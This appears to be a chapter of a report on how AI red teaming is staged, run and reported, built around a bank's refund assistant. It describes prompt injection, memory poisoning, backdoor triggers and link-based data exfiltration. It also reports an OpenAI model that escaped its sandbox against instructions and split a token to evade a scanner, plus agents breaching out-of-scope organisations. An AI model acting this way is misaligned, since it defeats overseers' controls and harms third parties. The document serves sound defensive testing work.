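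The developer is also best placed to test for harms that don't depend on a particular product. A forged statement is equally useful to a fraudster whether it comes from a bank's assistant or a travel agent's. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four areas, the first being model evaluation. The checklist for this area includes hate speech, discriminatory answers, code for cyberattacks and attempts to recover personal data from the model's training. If the developer didn't run these tests, each of its customers would have to, most with less access and expertise.

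Sabotaged training data is very hard to find at any other stage. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that people without access to the data will struggle to identify what an attacker has altered. It adds that red teaming can help mainly when testers already know something about the poisoned data, such as its statistical biases. If a saboteur had trained the model to approve any request containing a certain obscure phrase, the bank could attack its assistant for years without using that phrase. OWASP therefore asks model testers to check where a model came from, whether anyone has hidden malware in it, and how well the developer protected the training data.

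OWASP lists five documents that the model phase can produce: a report on weaknesses in the development process, an assessment of resistance to attack, an evaluation of built-in defences, a risk assessment, and an analysis of ethics and bias. These can help the developer decide whether to train the model further, add safeguards, release it or limit who may buy it, but they aren't enough for a bank to decide whether to give the model a tool for issuing refunds.

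### The model inside a product

At the application stage, testers work for the bank or a firm it hires. They can see the assistant's instructions, tools, permissions and logs, but they may have access to the model only through the supplier's interface.

The tests a bank can run depend on how it obtained the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes five arrangements. An organisation can build its own model, adapt one that another organisation has trained, use an open-source model as it is, adapt an open-source model, or send requests to a model that someone else runs. Adapting a model usually means *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of data. If the bank fine-tuned the model on its customers' records, the supplier's test results would apply to a different model from the one in use. The bank would also have to test whether the model reveals information about those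 customers. In the institute's example, a financial institution trains a model on customers' transactions, and an attacker then questions the model to work out who has taken out a loan.

Harguess and Ward note that penetration testers usually attack a replica of the model or a *staging environment* (a copy of the system used for testing) to avoid harming the live system. The copy must match the live system in the ways that affect test results. If the bank's copy records refunds without sending them to the payment software, testers could report a $3,000 refund that the real software would have rejected.

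The bank's instructions can create a weakness that the supplier could not have found. Suppose the bank tells the assistant to be flexible with customers in distress. This is decent customer service, but it probably helped the employee who invented bereavements. A tester should therefore attack the assistant while it is running under the exact instructions it will have at launch. She should also try to make it reveal those instructions, because a fraudster who knows the conditions for a refund can write a story that meets them.

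Outsiders can put text in front of the model through documents the assistant reads, such as payment references. OWASP recommends trying to plant false or hostile material in the databases that an application searches for answers. A good first step is to list every source the assistant reads and who can write to each one, since the list will probably include sources the designers never thought of as inputs.

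Ordinary text can become dangerous when a tool acts on it. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes systems in which a model writes database queries and another program runs them. If the bank's assistant looks up balances this way, a customer might persuade it to write a query that returns every customer's balance. In the supplier's tests, the same query would have been a correct answer to a programming question.

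Permissions determine how much damage such a query can do. If the lookup tool can open only the logged-in customer's account, the query will fail. OWASP cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that exposed sensitive data mainly by exploiting weak search permissions rather than weaknesses in the model itself. More safety training would have done little to stop them.

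The bank also has to test the people who rely on the assistant. An employee who reviews its refund decisions may approve the 201st without reading it because the previous 200 were correct. Testers can insert a few bad decisions and see whether she catches them. OWASP includes such excessive trust in its fourth area, along with failures that occur when people and AI hand work to each other.

Agents need longer tests because some threats extend beyond a single exchange. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists several, including unauthorised use of tools and lasting corruption of an agent's memory. For example, a fraudster might plant a false promise of compensation in the assistant's notes on Monday and ask for the money on Friday. Someone who tests each conversation separately will find both harmless.

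The evidence from this stage shows how far each attack got in the bank's own system and what stopped it. The bank can use it to decide whether to launch the assistant, reduce its permissions or remove the refund tool.

### The refund tool overturns a safe result

Suppose the supplier tests how its model responds to hard-luck stories by sending it 1,000 messages from imaginary bank customers who want a $90 fee refunded. In 120 replies, the model agrees that the customer should get the money back. The scorer finds no harmful replies, since a sympathetic reply alone costs nobody any money, and the supplier correctly reports a failure rate of zero.

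The bank then connects the model to its refund tool and sends the same 1,000 messages. If the assistant issues a refund each time it agrees that the customer deserves one, it will pay out $10,800, even though the model is the same and the supplier made no mistake.

Even if the supplier had published the 120 concessions, the bank couldn't have used them to predict its losses. The bank's instructions might make the assistant stricter or more generous than the bare model. Real customers may also argue for six messages, while the supplier's invented customers sent only one. The bank therefore has to measure how often the assistant makes concessions in its own system.

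A failure in the model can also be harmless in the product. For example, the supplier might report that a persistent user can get the model to promise him a $5,000 refund. The bank's payment software would reject the refund, so the bank would face only a disappointed customer and perhaps a complaint.

The Japan AI Safety Institute draws the same conclusion for systems that use a model run by someone else. A secure, well-tested model does not guarantee that the system around it is secure, so the red team should test the whole system. The institute still wants the team to collect other organisations' red-team results during planning.

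OWASP advises testers to take the weaknesses found in the model, try to reproduce them in the real system, and see whether other defences stop them. In one of its examples, an attacker gets a model to include an image link in its reply, with private data hidden in the web address. When the customer's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. Testers can find out from the model alone that it will write such a link, but they have to test the application to find out whether other software removes the address before it reaches the browser.

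An attack that succeeds on the model is therefore worth trying on the bank's assistant, but if no attack succeeds, the bank may learn very little about the assistant. Findings about capability probably transfer somewhat better. If experts can't get useful help with growing a virus from the model without safeguards, the bank's assistant is unlikely to provide it, unless the bank has added relevant data or tools.

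Some application tests don't need the model. OWASP notes that testers can check a content filter more efficiently with examples they write themselves than by trying to get the model to produce them. The bank could give its outgoing filter 200 replies containing other people's account details and count how many get through. This would also show how the filter might perform if a future version of the model disclosed such details more often.

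### After customers arrive

Once the assistant is in use, customers find faults by accident, fraudsters look for them, and bounty hunters report them if the bank pays enough. Staff can also compare thousands of real conversations and their results, which nobody could do before the launch.

Suppose the bank launches the assistant with a $5,000 daily cap on its payouts. Two months later, the bank introduces a $15 monthly account fee. The assistant's instructions tell it to refund fees charged by mistake, and many customers believe the unexpected fee is a mistake. By ten o'clock on the first Monday, the assistant has refunded 333 of them. The cap then blocks all further refunds that day, including refunds to customers the bank has charged twice.

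None of these customers attacked the assistant, and the red team could hardly have tested complaints about a fee that did not yet exist. The bank found the fault because the cap set off an alarm. Staff can correct the instructions that afternoon. But since honest customers can get $15 when a fee surprises them, the red team now has reason to investigate whether a dishonest customer might get $90 by pretending to be surprised about something else.

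Evidence from real use has a great advantage over a test because the messages come from the people the bank actually serves. But it is incomplete. Customers complain about wrongly refused refunds but seldom report undeserved ones, so the bank has to find those by checking a random sample of payments. Monitoring can also reveal attacks that testers were unlikely to find. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends watching for inputs that activate sabotage hidden in a model, so a run of odd refunds to customers who mention the same racehorse would deserve attention.

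New attacks can also make old evidence out of date. A message that defeats the assistant might appear on a public forum one evening and arrive from 50 accounts the next morning. The red team should also test variations of the message, since a rephrased version may get past a repair. The results will help the bank decide whether to repair the assistant, restrict it, go back to an earlier version or switch it off.

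### What should trigger another test?

The Japan AI Safety Institute calls for periodic red teaming after release and lists changes that should prompt it, including changes in the outside world that alter the data a system receives, new or modified security measures, further training of the model, and changes to its instructions. New threats and unexpected problems should also prompt it, particularly if the system learns from its users. The new account fee would have met two of these conditions, because it changed what customers asked for and led the bank to rewrite the instructions.

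The bank should add its own triggers for retesting: a new tool, wider permissions, another source of documents, a different group of users, and a new version of the model from the supplier. OWASP also recommends retesting after repairs. A repair can introduce faults. For example, an assistant changed to be more suspicious of bereavement claims may start refusing refunds to customers who are bereaved.

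A change can matter even if it does not affect the model's behaviour. Suppose the bank raises the limit on a single refund from $100 to $500. The fraud ring's attack would succeed no more often than before, but its 20 expected refunds could now be for $490 each instead of $90, or $9,800 in total instead of $1,800. The daily cap would limit the loss to $5,000 a day, but the ring would have good reason to return each day. The red team needs to repeat the test with attackers who are willing to work harder for the larger payoff.

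Not every change calls for a full exercise, so the bank can check which of its earlier findings a change affects. If it replaces the outgoing filter, it should repeat the attacks that the old filter stopped, but it has no particular reason to retest the payment limit. If the supplier replaces the model, every result that depended on the model's behaviour may no longer hold, though the payment software will still reject a refund above the limit.

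ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification that gives an overview of AI testing, recommends monitoring a model in use by periodically repeating its initial tests. This is an easy way to notice changes, especially ones the supplier didn't announce. The bank could send the assistant the same 300 messages every night and investigate if its answers shifted, though a fixed list can't reveal attacks invented after it was written.

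### Published schemes define stages differently

ISO/IEC's overview, which belongs to the same series as the planned specification on red teaming, relates its test processes to an example life cycle from another ISO/IEC standard. It also defines a sequence of *test levels*, each with its own objectives and kind of thing to test. Small pieces of code come first, followed by the data, the model, the connections between components, the whole system and finally its acceptability to users. A project can skip a level, but the order generally stays the same.

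OWASP's four areas of testing are the model, implementation, system and runtime. The implementation area covers safeguards and retrieved documents, while the system area covers infrastructure and suppliers' components. Runtime testing examines how people, business processes and other AI systems interact with the product. It can begin before release, for example when a bank tests how its staff respond to an AI assistant's bad refund decisions.

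The Japan AI Safety Institute divides red teaming into work done before and after a system's release. It wants the first exercise to take place before release, and risk analysis to start while the system is still being planned. Harguess and Ward want security checks at every step of CRISP-ML(Q), a process model for machine learning projects that runs from understanding the business need to monitoring the finished system.

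The table compares the four schemes and shows where each would probably put an attack on the bank's refund tool in a staging copy.

| Scheme | What separates the stages | Stages | Attack on the refund tool before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Part of the system or its use | Model, implementation, system, runtime | Implementation, perhaps also system and runtime |
| ISO/IEC | Kind of item tested, in order | Unit, data quality, model, integration, system, acceptance | Integration or system |
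| Japan AI Safety Institute | Date of release | Before release, after release | Before release |
| Harguess and Ward | Step in building and running the system | Business understanding, data engineering, model development, evaluation, deployment, monitoring | Evaluation or deployment |

If the bank repeated the attack a year later, the exercise would stay in the same OWASP area but move from the pre-release to the post-release half of the Japanese scheme. Describing both exercises only as "system-level testing" would omit when they took place, and labelling them only "pre-release" and "post-release" would omit what the testers attacked.

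The schemes also differ on the order of testing. ISO/IEC expects a fairly stable sequence from small components to the whole system. OWASP presents its areas as phases and argues that testing the model first catches many problems early, but it also says that organisations won't carry out the phases simultaneously or even in sequence in practice. It therefore adds a separate life-cycle view, which runs from acquiring a model through experimentation and training to use. This order suits a bank that acquires a model better than the supplier that has to train it first.

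OWASP's areas overlap as well. Tests of limits on how often someone can use the system appear in the checklists for implementation, system and runtime. This is sensible, because a limit can fail in the program that enforces it, in the infrastructure or through the way people use the product. But two testers could do the same work and file it under different phases. Whichever scheme they followed, they would avoid confusion by recording which version and components they tested, and when.

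Dividing the work at the release date also makes it unclear whose release counts. When the supplier starts selling its model, its work moves into the post-release stage, while the bank may still be months from launching an assistant. A jailbreak discovered in those months is a post-release finding for the supplier but a pre-release finding for the bank. The Japanese guide largely avoids this problem by referring to the release of the system under test, but a reader who sees only "tested before release" won't know which release the writer meant.

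### Developers use models before they release them

Even for a single developer, release may not happen at one moment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when OpenAI began using an unreleased model internally. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored this use, but the model still behaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

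In one incident, OpenAI asked the model to enter the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's own instructions, which were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent outside access, and earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this model spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted the entry.

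OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A model the public could not use had therefore influenced public work and another developer's model.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the computers that ran the evaluation. A security scanner detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. It openly explained that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI argues that a safeguard that approves or blocks single actions may miss their combined effect, because each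 step could look acceptable by itself. A red team that tests only short tasks could also miss this effect.

OpenAI suspended the internal use and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

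This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work better on failures the company already knew about, but weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model won't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. The severity ratings are debatable too. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. A tester who rated the attempt by what it could have done would probably have given it a higher severity.

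OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but did not say how many sessions that covered. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing before deployment with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or go back. This argument is sound as long as the early use is contained. The contest entry got out of its sandbox, so the limits on internal use need to be red teamed before that use begins.

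These incidents are hard to classify as either testing or use. The contest entry happened during an internal evaluation that was meant to measure the model's skill but also exposed a hole in the sandbox. Although the model was unreleased, it already had tools, permissions and users, so it needed to be tested as an application. OpenAI learned of the failures by monitoring the model as it worked, as companies normally do after a launch.

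It makes more sense to treat each expansion of access as a separate release. A developer might give a model first to a few researchers, then to all its staff, then to selected customers and finally to the public. Each step brings new users and perhaps new tools, and someone has to decide whether the existing evidence covers them.

The bank has the same decision to make on a smaller scale. Suppose it plans to let 50 employees try the assistant on their own accounts, with real refunds, three months before the public launch. The red team should attack the refund tool before the trial begins, because the tool can pay out money from the first day. The team should attack it again before the public launch, when the assistant will be closer to its final form.

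## How must an exercise be run and reported for others to rely on it?

Before the bank lets 50 employees try the assistant with real refunds, its chief risk officer will read a report on a red-team exercise she did not attend. She can't repeat every attack, so she has to judge from the report what the team did and whether its failed attacks are evidence that the assistant can resist attack.

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides a red teaming exercise into 15 steps, from the decision to start to the checks after repairs. For the 2025 revision of its guide, it ran an exercise on an AI system that looks up documents before it answers, and published examples of the resulting paperwork.

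### Before anyone attacks

The manager responsible for the system, or the security department, proposes the exercise, and senior management decides whether to go ahead (step 1). The proposal covers the purpose, the likely threats, the schedule, the cost and the people. If the bank's directors have approved the proposal, they will find it harder to refuse money for repairs later.

In step 2 the manager finds the budget and the staff. The institute wants the team to include an *attack planner*, who knows how attackers work and is independent of the manager, as well as experts on the system and its field. For the refund assistant, a field expert might be a clerk who has settled refund disputes for ten years. If the bank hires an outside firm, the contract should protect confidential information, forbid subcontracting, allow audits and state who is liable if something breaks. OWASP publishes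 criteria for evaluating firms that offer AI red teaming.

The planner must be independent of the manager, but the manager controls the budget and may choose the outside firm, which could weaken that independence. The bank could avoid this conflict by letting the chief risk officer hire the team.

The team then writes its plan (step 3). It collects diagrams of the system, the assistant's instructions and the permissions of each tool, and decides how much the attackers should know. In a *black-box* test they know nothing about how the system works inside, in a *white-box* test they have its design, and in a *grey-box* test they have part of it. The bank will probably need a mixture of these tests, because it can share the code of its own reply filter but can only reach the supplier's model through an interface.

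The plan also specifies how far the team must take an attack. The team may show only that the attack is possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. If the goal is an undeserved refund, the team could point to an outdated component with a known flaw, get the assistant to write the refund order, or get $90 paid into a test account.

In step 4 the bank provides accounts, access keys and logs, and warns people whose systems the attacks could affect. The institute also suggests suppressing alarms where necessary, because the attacks may set off many of them. But it later asks the team to report whether the system's operators detected each successful attack. If the bank has switched off the alarms, the operators' failure to detect an attack doesn't show that they would miss a real fraudster, and the report should list detection as "not measured".

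Step 5 is to agree on whom the team calls if something goes wrong, when it must stop and how the bank will restore a damaged system. A real attack could also happen during the exercise, and staff who assume that every odd refund is the red team's work could lose hours before responding. If the team finds an urgent and critical weakness, it tells the bank at once, without waiting for the report.

### Why risks come before attacks

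A *risk scenario* describes where something could go wrong in a system and what damage would follow. An *attack scenario* describes how an attacker would cause this, including where they would start and which methods they would combine. The institute has the team write risk scenarios first (step 6), then derive attack scenarios from them (step 7).

To write the risk scenarios, the team traces how information moves through the system and lists what needs protection. It has to consider toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. The attack planner then points out places that look weak, technical staff judge whether an attack there is feasible and how far the damage could spread, and managers estimate the cost to the business. At the bank, the planner might notice that the assistant reads payment references. An engineer would confirm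 that anyone can write a reference by sending a customer one cent, and the fraud department would estimate the loss.

Identifying possible losses before choosing attacks matters because testers tend to use the attacks they know. A specialist in extracting hidden instructions could spend a week successfully extracting them from the assistant without asking whether anybody would lose money. This order also exposes gaps. If the report groups the attacks by risk, a reader can see that the team tried eleven ways to get an undeserved refund and no ways to access another customer's balance, which she would probably miss in a plain list of attacks. OWASP AI Exchange also puts identifying threats before designing attack scenarios.

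Risk scenarios can also include harm without an attacker, such as a customer accidentally receiving dangerous advice. They will still omit anything nobody in the meeting imagined, so the institute lets the team add or change attack scenarios after seeing how the system responds.

For each attack scenario, the team asks whether hostile text can get past the input checks or into a document the model reads, whether it can make the model produce something harmful, and whether that output can get past later checks and do damage. A payment reference that asks for a $3,000 refund might pass the first two tests but fail the third because of the $100 limit.

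The team ranks the scenarios to fit the time and money available and drops any that would cause ethical, legal or social problems. The institute wants high-risk scenarios to appear in the report even if the team decided not to carry them out. For example, the bank's team might decide not to impersonate a real customer's widow on the telephone, even though a fraudster might do it.

### From attack to repair

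The attack (step 8) has three parts. First, the team sends the system a wide range of known attack prompts, usually with automated tools, to find out which types work. The tools report many false successes, so experienced testers check promising results by hand. Next, the team starts with the damage it wants to cause, identifies the output that would cause it, and writes a message that might produce that output. Finally, it runs the whole sequence against the complete system and adapts to the results. An AI agent can invent further attacks, but a skilled person still has to give it a goal and a strategy.

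The team keeps records throughout the exercise (step 9). For manual tests, the institute recommends a *proxy*, a program that sits between the tester and the system and stores every message. Engineers later use the records to repeat attacks on the repaired system, running an attack many times if it originally worked only occasionally.

In step 10 the bank closes the test accounts and restores any defences it relaxed. If it forgets to close an account with special permissions, the exercise will have created a weakness.

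The attack planner analyses the results (step 11) and writes a report (step 12), which describes the conditions of the test, the routes into the system and the scenarios. For each successful attack, it includes the actual messages and replies, the reason for counting it as a success, and the likely damage. People responsible for the system can correct factual errors. The manager then writes the final report (step 13), which adds the consequences for the business.

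This division of labour makes sense inside a company, because the manager knows the business better than the attackers do. But the person whose launch is at stake then writes the version that senior management may read. Anyone relying on the result should ask for the planner's report too. The bank could also let the planner attach a note of disagreement to the final report.

In step 14, the manager draws up a repair plan with emergency, provisional and lasting measures. The red team dissolves once senior management has approved the plan. In step 15, management reviews progress and orders another test if necessary. The original testers may be working elsewhere by then, so their successors will depend on the records.

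OWASP lists eight phases in its October 2026 manual. The scope of the planned ISO/IEC specification, as published by ISS, mentions planning, execution and reporting. The table shows roughly how the two correspond.

| Japan AI Safety Institute | OWASP | Planned ISO/IEC specification |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–5: decide, staff, plan, prepare, agree on escalation | Planning | Planning |
| Steps 6–7: risk scenarios, then attack scenarios | Reconnaissance, attack surface mapping | Identifying risks, objectives and attack vectors |
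| Steps 8–10: attack, record, clean up | Exploitation, persistence | Execution |
| Steps 11–13: analyse and report | Impact assessment, reporting | Documenting and reporting |
| Steps 14–15: repair and follow up | Remediation | Not listed separately |

OWASP makes persistence a separate phase, which suits an attacker who breaks in and stays. Under the Japanese procedure, a team would have to include persistence in its attack scenarios. The Japanese team also gets much of its information from the system's owners, whereas reconnaissance in security testing usually means gathering information as an attacker would. The institute is more explicit about the need to check that repairs work.

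### A checklist for the reader

A team can follow every step of an exercise and still produce a result that nobody else can use. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, and these are equally useful to readers of its report.

The questions for the planning stage cover which version of the system the team will test and which safeguards that version already has. They also cover whether the team wants to illustrate a few weaknesses, search for a broad range or assess the risk of a particular one, and how it will judge success. Others concern why the team's members were chosen, how many are outsiders, what expertise and blind spots they have, and what they stand to gain or lose by taking part.

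Feffer and colleagues ask what time, computing power, instructions, access, methods and tools the testers have during the exercise, and whether these resources realistically match the adversary's. Their questions for afterwards include who will see the report and why the organisers are withholding any details. They also ask what the exercise cost, whether it met its own criteria, who will make the repairs, and how anybody will know that the repairs worked.

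The question about gains and losses tests independence. An outside consultant is not very independent if she needs the manager's goodwill for her next contract. An employee may be more independent if she reports to the chief risk officer and her bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

Access can partly make up for lack of time. A fraud ring may probe the assistant for a year, while the red team has three weeks. Testers who can read the assistant's instructions can skip much of the guesswork the ring would have to do. The report should state what access the testers had and how many hours they worked. Feffer and colleagues found that organisers usually disclosed the costs of exercises with crowdworkers but not of those with experts, so readers may not know how much expert effort went into an exercise that found no problems.

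The red team needs expertise relevant to the claims it makes. Someone skilled at writing jailbreaks may not know that the bank's terms entitle a customer to a refund, and could count a correct payment as a failure. The team should also set its scoring rules before it sees any results. Otherwise, if the assistant promised a refund but never paid it, the team could count the attack as successful in a report meant to secure funding for repairs, but as failed in one meant to support a launch.

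Feffer and colleagues ask whether others could reproduce the activity, but the list should also include how many times the testers repeated each attack. Without that number, "The assistant paid a refund" could describe one success in one attempt or one in 500. The list should also include what the team did not test, and why. A team that has kept its discarded risk scenarios can answer this easily.

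Here is how the bank might report the bereavement weakness, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A story about a bereavement gets refunds that bank policy does not allow. |
| System | Assistant 1.3, with the supplier's July model and the launch instructions, in a staging copy with the live payment rules. |
| Attacker | A customer with an ordinary login and no inside help. |
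| Testers | Two risk-department employees and one consultant. The chief risk officer hired the consultant. |
| Access and time | Full instructions but no access to the model's weights; 15 working days, three of them on this finding. |
| Success rule, fixed on day one | The test ledger shows a payment, and two refund specialists separately judge it undeserved. |
| Result | 14 refunds of $90 from 200 identical messages, each from a new account: 7 per cent (95 per cent interval, about 4 to 11). |
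| Possible loss | $12,600 if 2,000 accounts each sent the message once, without a daily cap. This is a calculation, not a test. |
| Detection | Not measured; alarms were off. |
| Repair and retest | Engineers rewrote the instructions. None of 200 repeats and none of 300 new messages then got a refund. |
| Owner | Head of digital services, who must confirm the repair before the staff trial. |
| Not tested | Messages in Welsh, conversations of more than ten messages, instructions hidden in payment references, and many accounts acting together. |

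The chief risk officer can see from the last row that she shouldn't use this entry to reassure the board about the fraud ring. The bank has good reason to keep the exact message secret, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that attackers could exploit a leaked report. But a version for outsiders could omit the message and keep everything else in the table.

### Who should do the testing?

An in-house team knows the system, can start early and remains available to help engineers with repairs. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, note that employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. Company norms or non-disclosure agreements may also stop them from raising concerns publicly. They often understand the technology well but have little training in the languages, law, history or ethics that judging harm may require.

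Outside experts can fill some of these gaps. In a survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that the leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that most came from online safety and cybersecurity. They add that companies may reward such experts with prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities instead of money. Experts who hope for a job at the company have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

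Companies can also outsource the work to data-services firms, often overseas. This costs less than keeping a permanent team but makes it harder to find out who did the testing and under what conditions.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside the developer's organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit them. An evaluator who is present for months can learn about failed tests, discarded versions and disagreements that never reach a report. She may also come to share the developer's assumptions, and the developer can still limit her access, as Mowshowitz complains OpenAI has done. The job title doesn't specify what evaluators can see or whether they can publish without permission, so readers should look for both details in the report.

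Opening an exercise to the public brings in the widest variety of testers. At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers removed enough technical barriers for novices, even children, to take part. But members of the public rarely have much time or access, and Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with limited time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Risks that take longer to test for may be missed.

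*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026), a 27 July post by a member of Microsoft's own red team, presents the company's External Red Team Alliance as a global partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks and improve security testing. Regional experts could, for example, recognise a threat in local slang that an American tester would take for a joke. How far others can rely on the alliance's findings will depend on whether its members can choose what to attack and publish results that Microsoft dislikes.

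The bank can split the work between groups. Its own staff can look for weaknesses from the first design meeting, and people who don't depend on the assistant's manager can test the claims the directors intend to rely on.

### Whose idea of failure?

The success rule in the bank's report counts undeserved refunds, which cost the bank money, but not wrongful refusals, which cost customers money. The assistant might believe a bereavement story in fluent English and reject the same story from a recent immigrant, and the red team's figures would still look excellent. If the bank had asked customers and debt advisers to help write the rule, they might have given priority to wrongful refusals.

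Gillespie and colleagues argue that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what counts as harmful. They compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms asked their own engineers and other employees to judge posts. Those employees did not reflect the platforms' range of users and often underestimated the harm to women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities.

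The research institute Data & Society wrote *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit. In connection with the report, the institute raises the same issue of who gets to define "harm", "flaw" or "model misbehavior", and it sees red teaming as a way to involve more communities in overseeing AI. According to Digital Government Hub's summary, the report calls for public involvement, attention to unequal power and critical thinking that goes beyond technical stress tests.

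Wider participation would probably have caught the bank's one-sided rule. Someone would still have to choose a rule, since customers, debt advisers and directors may rank the failures differently. The report should name the people who chose the rule and record any serious objection to it. Participation can also become exploitative. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become a mere transaction.

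The work can also hurt the testers. Gillespie and colleagues compare them to content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies and whose well-being did not get proper attention for too long. A red-teamer's job may require her to provoke such material as well as read it. The essay draws on the researchers' observations and earlier work, not on a new study of red-teamers, so it can't establish how common or severe the harm is. They want computer scientists and social scientists to study it together.

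The bank can protect its testers without waiting for that study. An employee whose father recently died shouldn't have to make up test scenarios about dead parents, and a tester who spends her days trying to make the assistant encourage self-harm should be able to stop, change tasks or see a counsellor. Contractors need the same protection as staff. If nobody is willing to test a subject, the report should list it as untested.

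### When the system under test can act

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The people running any test of an agent may therefore no longer control everything that happens in it.

Security testers wrote their rules of engagement for human attackers, who can read a list of permitted targets and ask someone when they are unsure. An AI agent may overlook the list, misunderstand it or treat it as an obstacle to get around. The client's permission does not cover a resulting attack on another organisation's computers, because a bank, for example, can authorise attacks only on its own.

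Suppose the bank's red team uses an AI agent to look for customer data in the staging copy, and an engineer has left the copy's internet connection open. The agent finds a stored password for the firm that prints the bank's cards, uses it and starts downloading files. The printing firm has suffered a break-in, even though the written scope named only the bank's systems and no human tester chose the new target.

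The scope therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach, as well as everything the team wants it to attack. The bank should block all outside connections except those on a short list, replace real passwords with dummies and check that no invented company in the scenario has a real company's web address. Before the agent starts, a tester should try to get out of the sandbox herself, for example by contacting an outside server that the bank owns. If she succeeds, the exercise should not start until the bank has closed the gap. The bank should also tell the agent to stay inside the sandbox, but this instruction can't replace blocking the connections.

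A sealed sandbox makes the test less realistic and may help a model recognise that it is being tested. The team can reduce the problem by building imitation websites and company networks inside the sandbox, which the model can attack without hurting anyone. The team shouldn't give the sandbox an open internet connection to make the test more realistic.

The Japanese guide says the team should agree on stop conditions, but for an agent these have to take effect as fast as the agent acts. The bank could have a separate program halt the run if the agent contacts an address that isn't on the list, uses a password the team didn't issue, or tries to alter its own monitoring. A person outside the red team should also watch the run and have the power to end it. Ending it means stopping every process the agent has started and cancelling its access, because a copy or a scheduled task could keep running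 after the main program closes. If the agent has reached another organisation, the bank must tell that organisation at once and keep the logs.

An out-of-scope action also belongs in the findings. The report should describe both the engineer's mistake, which explains how the agent could reach the card printer, and the agent's decision to use the password, which is evidence about how it might behave elsewhere. If the monitor halted the agent six minutes into a two-hour run, the team must not count that run among those in which the agent found nothing.

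## What happens when laws and contracts use the term?

Readers of the bank's report hardly need the term "red teaming", because the report states who attacked what, with what access and for how long. A statute or contract may use the term without giving those details. Once a fine, a defence in court or an invoice depends on the term, people who were content to use it differently have a reason to argue about what it means.

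Legislators have mostly avoided the argument over what red teaming is, perhaps by accident. They tend to list the term beside broader ones such as "testing", so a court can often decide a case without defining it. Contracts are more likely to rely on the term alone.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. These are models whose capabilities or reach could seriously affect areas such as public health or security across the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

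The Act mentions red teaming in an annex on technical documentation, as an example of the internal or external adversarial testing that providers are asked to describe. It defines neither "red teaming" nor "adversarial testing". A provider could therefore argue that running a list of known attack prompts overnight meets its duty. That argument would be risky, because the testing must also reflect the state of the art and help to identify systemic risks, and a two-year-old list would do neither very well. These two conditions constrain a provider that wants to do the minimum more than the word "adversarial" does.

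The demand for standardised protocols is harder to reconcile with red teamers' need to adapt. A provider can meet both by standardising the red teamers' access, hours and records while letting them choose their attacks.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply. It lists red teaming as one of several methods of evaluating a model, alongside benchmarks and trials with novices, so it doesn't make red teaming compulsory either. But under the code, evaluators should be as skilled at eliciting dangerous behaviour from the model as the people who might realistically misuse it, which in effect requires a threat model. Article 55 also allows other routes. A provider that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to have met the duties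 the standard covers. One that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has complied by other adequate means.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

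This should give the bank little comfort. Its supplier could comply fully without ever testing the model on refunds, because a fraud ring that steals $180,000 from one bank is not a systemic risk.

### Defences for companies that test

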